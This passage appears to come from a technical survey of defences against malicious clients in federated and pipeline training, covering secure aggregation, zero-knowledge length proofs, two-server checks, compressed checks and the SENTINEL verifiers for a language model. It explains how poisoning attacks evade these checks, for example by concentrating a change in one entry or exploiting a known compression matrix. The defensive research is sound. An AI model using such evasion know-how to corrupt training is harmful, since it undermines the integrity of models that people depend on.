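The trials have to be independent, and updates from the same run usually aren't, because they share the same clients, data and starting model. If 200 updates come from ten runs, and each run either catches all its attackers or misses them all, the effective sample size is ten. The miss rate could then be as high as 26%.

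The limit also applies only to the attack tested. An adaptive attacker doesn't choose at random from the tested attacks, so even filtering out a million reversed updates would give no limit for a different attack.

### Secure aggregation hides the evidence

Under secure aggregation, the coordinator cannot inspect individual updates because each client adds random masks that cancel only in the sum. In the five-client example from the beginning, the coordinator would see the total of −50 but not that one client had sent −54. It could discard the whole round but not the attacker's update alone.

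Updates are worth hiding because they can reveal what traffic a site sees. Aljumaily and colleagues tried to infer each oilfield site's mix of traffic from its unmasked updates. Their top three guesses included the site's most over-represented class, often a type of attack, 70% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

Chen and colleagues list 14 federated learning platforms. Seven support secure aggregation, and only three offer a robust aggregation rule such as Krum. Two offer both but may not be able to run them together.

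### Proofs of length

A client can prove that its hidden update is short enough. It sends a commitment to each number in the update, which hides the number and prevents the client from changing it later. It also sends a zero-knowledge proof that the update's length is at most R, which reveals nothing else about the update.

This suits a ball centred at zero, and it can also work for a ball around any published centre, since subtracting a known vector from a hidden one is easy. It does not work for a ball centred on the median of the current updates, because nobody can see the updates to compute the median.

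An honest client can always pass a length check by clipping its update first. *PRECAD* (2021), which uses two servers to check lengths, notes that passing therefore reveals nothing about an honest client. The check also never rejects an honest client that clips, although clipping still weakens updates from unusual clients.

The main overhead is the data each client must send. In *RoFL* (2021), a client with a 262,000-parameter model had to send 75 MB to prove a limit on its update's length, 72 times the size of the plain update. Proving a limit on the largest entry took 51 MB, 48 times the plain update's size. At the same rate, the length proof for a million-parameter model would need about 290 MB per client per round.

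Checking a random sample of entries saves much of this. *RoFL* assumes that a successful attack must push at least 0.5% of the entries over the limit. Under that assumption, checking about 3,700 random entries would miss an attack less than once in 100 million times. But an attacker who put the whole change in one entry, as El Mhamdi and colleagues did against distance-based rules, would pass almost 99% of the time.

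*Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2023) estimates an update's length from random projections. Honest clients almost always pass, but an update slightly over the limit may pass too. *Armadillo* (2025) describes a similar gap in an approximate proof for an update's largest entry. Updates below a bound B pass, those above a larger bound B′ fail, and those in between may pass. A coordinator who relied on this proof alone would have to calculate the possible harm from B′.

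Clients may also want evidence that the coordinator applied its filter honestly. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), the coordinator publishes proofs that it computed the cosines correctly and followed its threshold. The proofs do not reveal the updates or how many clients the coordinator rejected. But the coordinator normally needs the updates to produce such proofs, so clients still have to trust it with them.

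### Two servers that do not collude

A client can also split its update into two random-looking parts and send one to each of two servers. An entry of 0.9 might become 37.2 and −36.3. Neither server can learn anything about the update from its part alone, but together they can compute some functions of the full update.

In the system by Aljumaily and colleagues, the servers check each update's length and direction and learn only whether it passed. With ten sites and 2,319 parameters, each round used 1.72 MiB of communication, about 19 times as much as federated averaging. Clipping the hidden updates would raise this to an estimated 27 times. These figures are partly estimates because the experiments simulated the secure comparison and several other cryptographic steps.

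The pass or fail result can leak information. With a tight radius, sites with unusual data fail more often, so a record of failures reveals which sites they are. If the servers collude, they can recover every update. Anyone can check that the total includes all the accepted updates, but not that the servers accepted the right ones.

### Checks on compressed updates

Encrypted arithmetic is slow, so Qin, Yang and Tang (2025), in *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression*, shrink each update before checking its length. They also use two servers:

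1. The client adds a random mask r to its update g and sends g + r to server A. Server B knows r, because the client gave it the seed that generates the mask.
2. Server A multiplies g + r by a random matrix that reduces its d entries to k. Server B does the same to r.
3. The servers compute the squared length from ‖g‖² = ‖g + r‖² + ‖r‖² − 2(g + r)·r. Only the last term needs encryption, because it combines numbers from both servers.
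4. Server B works out the cosine between the full update and a reference from a root dataset. It then sets the weights as in FLTrust.

For a single entry with g = 0.9 and r = 5, step 3 gives 34.81 + 25 − 59 = 0.81, which is 0.9².

The scheme does not measure distance from a centre, but server B could calculate it without learning anything more:

‖g − g₀‖² = ‖g‖² + ‖g₀‖² − 2g·g₀,

where g₀ is the reference update. A hypersphere filter around g₀ could therefore use the same protocol.

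Qin and colleagues kept one entry in 10,000 for a network with 11.2 million parameters, or about 1,120 entries. Under the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, if k is at least (4 + 2 ln(1/δ))/ε², a random projection to k dimensions changes a squared length by at most a fraction ε, with probability 1 − δ. About 330 dimensions are enough for an error of 20% with 99% confidence, regardless of the model's size.

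A 20% error is acceptable for rescaling updates, but it widens the narrow range of distances measured for honest updates. If the coordinator compressed the million-parameter example to 1,120 entries, the shift at the three-sigma boundary would rise from 0.065 to about 0.36.

The compressed version needed 25 to 35 times less computation than the uncompressed version and 17 times less communication between the servers. Clients still send the full masked update, so their uploads did not shrink. Computation fell by far less than the 10,000-fold compression, probably because compressing the updates takes computation too. At the speeds Qin and colleagues measured, encrypted arithmetic on all 11.2 million entries would take about nine hours per client on one processor. On 1,120 entries it would take about three seconds, but multiplying by the random matrix to compress the update would add about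 ten minutes. A graphics chip could do that multiplication much faster.

Accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary FLTrust when up to 40% of clients were malicious. But none of the attacks targeted the compression. The compression matrix erases nearly all directions, so a client who knew the matrix could add a huge vector to its update without changing the compressed length. The servers therefore have to keep the matrix secret. The experiments also used 512-bit encryption keys, a size that researchers first broke in 1999. Secure keys would slow the encrypted steps.

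Server B learns the length of each client's update and its cosine with the reference, and server A learns each client's weight. As with the oilfield system, two colluding servers could recover everything.

### SENTINEL: checking the training of large models

In pipeline training, where each machine holds one stage (a few layers) of a large model, a malicious worker can corrupt the activations, the numbers that layers pass forward, or the gradients that travel back. SENTINEL, the system by Dolatabadi and colleagues, places trusted verifiers between the stages. Several workers hold copies of each stage and process different data, so a verifier can compare them with the stage's recent history:

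1. Keep a moving average of the stage's signals. For activations, the new average is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the workers' current mean. For gradients, the split is 80% and 20%.
2. Measure how far each worker's signal is from the average in four ways: mean absolute difference, normalised Euclidean distance, share of entries with the opposite sign, and difference between the two distributions of values.
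3. Flag a worker if any distance is more than k interquartile ranges from the median of recent distances.
4. Ban the worker after five violations, or immediately if a distance is 100 times the threshold. A violation expires after 100 clean steps.

The usual value of k, 1.5, comes from the boxplot rule, which measures from the quartiles rather than the median. If honest signals are normally distributed and the cutoff is measured from the median, k = 1.5 would flag 4.3% of them on each test. SENTINEL adjusts k during training to keep false positives below a chosen rate, such as 1%.

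In the main experiments, 128 workers trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, and a quarter of the workers in each stage were malicious. All workers behaved honestly for the first 1,000 steps, and then checking began. Without an attack, the final loss was 3.82.

| Attack | Attackers caught | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations replaced by zeros | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
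| Activations 100 steps old | 100% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Gradients replaced by ones | 100% | 3.82 | 10.63 |
| Gradients with subtle noise | 79% | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Gradients reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Signs of 1% of gradient entries flipped | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

SENTINEL stopped the attacks that would have ruined training. Those it missed left the loss at 3.99 instead of 3.82, which means about 19% higher perplexity. Dolatabadi and colleagues describe this effect as limited, but it is substantial for a language model.

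Against a mixture of attacks, using all four distance measures gave a loss of 3.83, compared with 10.27 for normalised Euclidean distance alone. When the verifiers compared workers only with the current average, without using their history, 77% of the workers they flagged were honest. A larger model was harder to protect without retuning. At 1.2 billion parameters, SENTINEL caught every worker who sent old activations, but more than 60% of its flags were wrong.

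The adaptive attackers kept their own moving averages and gradually shifted their signals towards a chosen target. SENTINEL detected all of them, but none of them adjusted the shift to stay below the threshold, as an attacker who knew the threshold would.

A theorem covers attackers who stay below the threshold, τ. If fewer than half of the workers in each stage are malicious, training converges to a region around a point where the loss is flat. The region's size is proportional to τ, so halving the threshold halves the limit on the harm but causes more false alarms. The theorem assumes a fixed threshold and a simpler training algorithm than the one in the experiments. It limits general disruption of training but not specific hidden behaviours, and Dolatabadi and colleagues list backdoors among the remaining threats.

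The assumption that each stage has an honest majority is stronger than it looks. The experiments placed exactly two attackers among the eight workers in each stage. If the system assigned the same workers at random, attackers would have about an 80% chance of making up at least half of at least one stage. More copies of each stage would reduce this risk.

In some decentralised reinforcement learning systems, workers use the current model to write answers to problems and send back only the text, which a central machine scores and uses to compute the update. A hypersphere filter does not directly apply here because the workers send no update vectors to test. The coordinator instead needs to check that the text came from the right model and that its score is correct.
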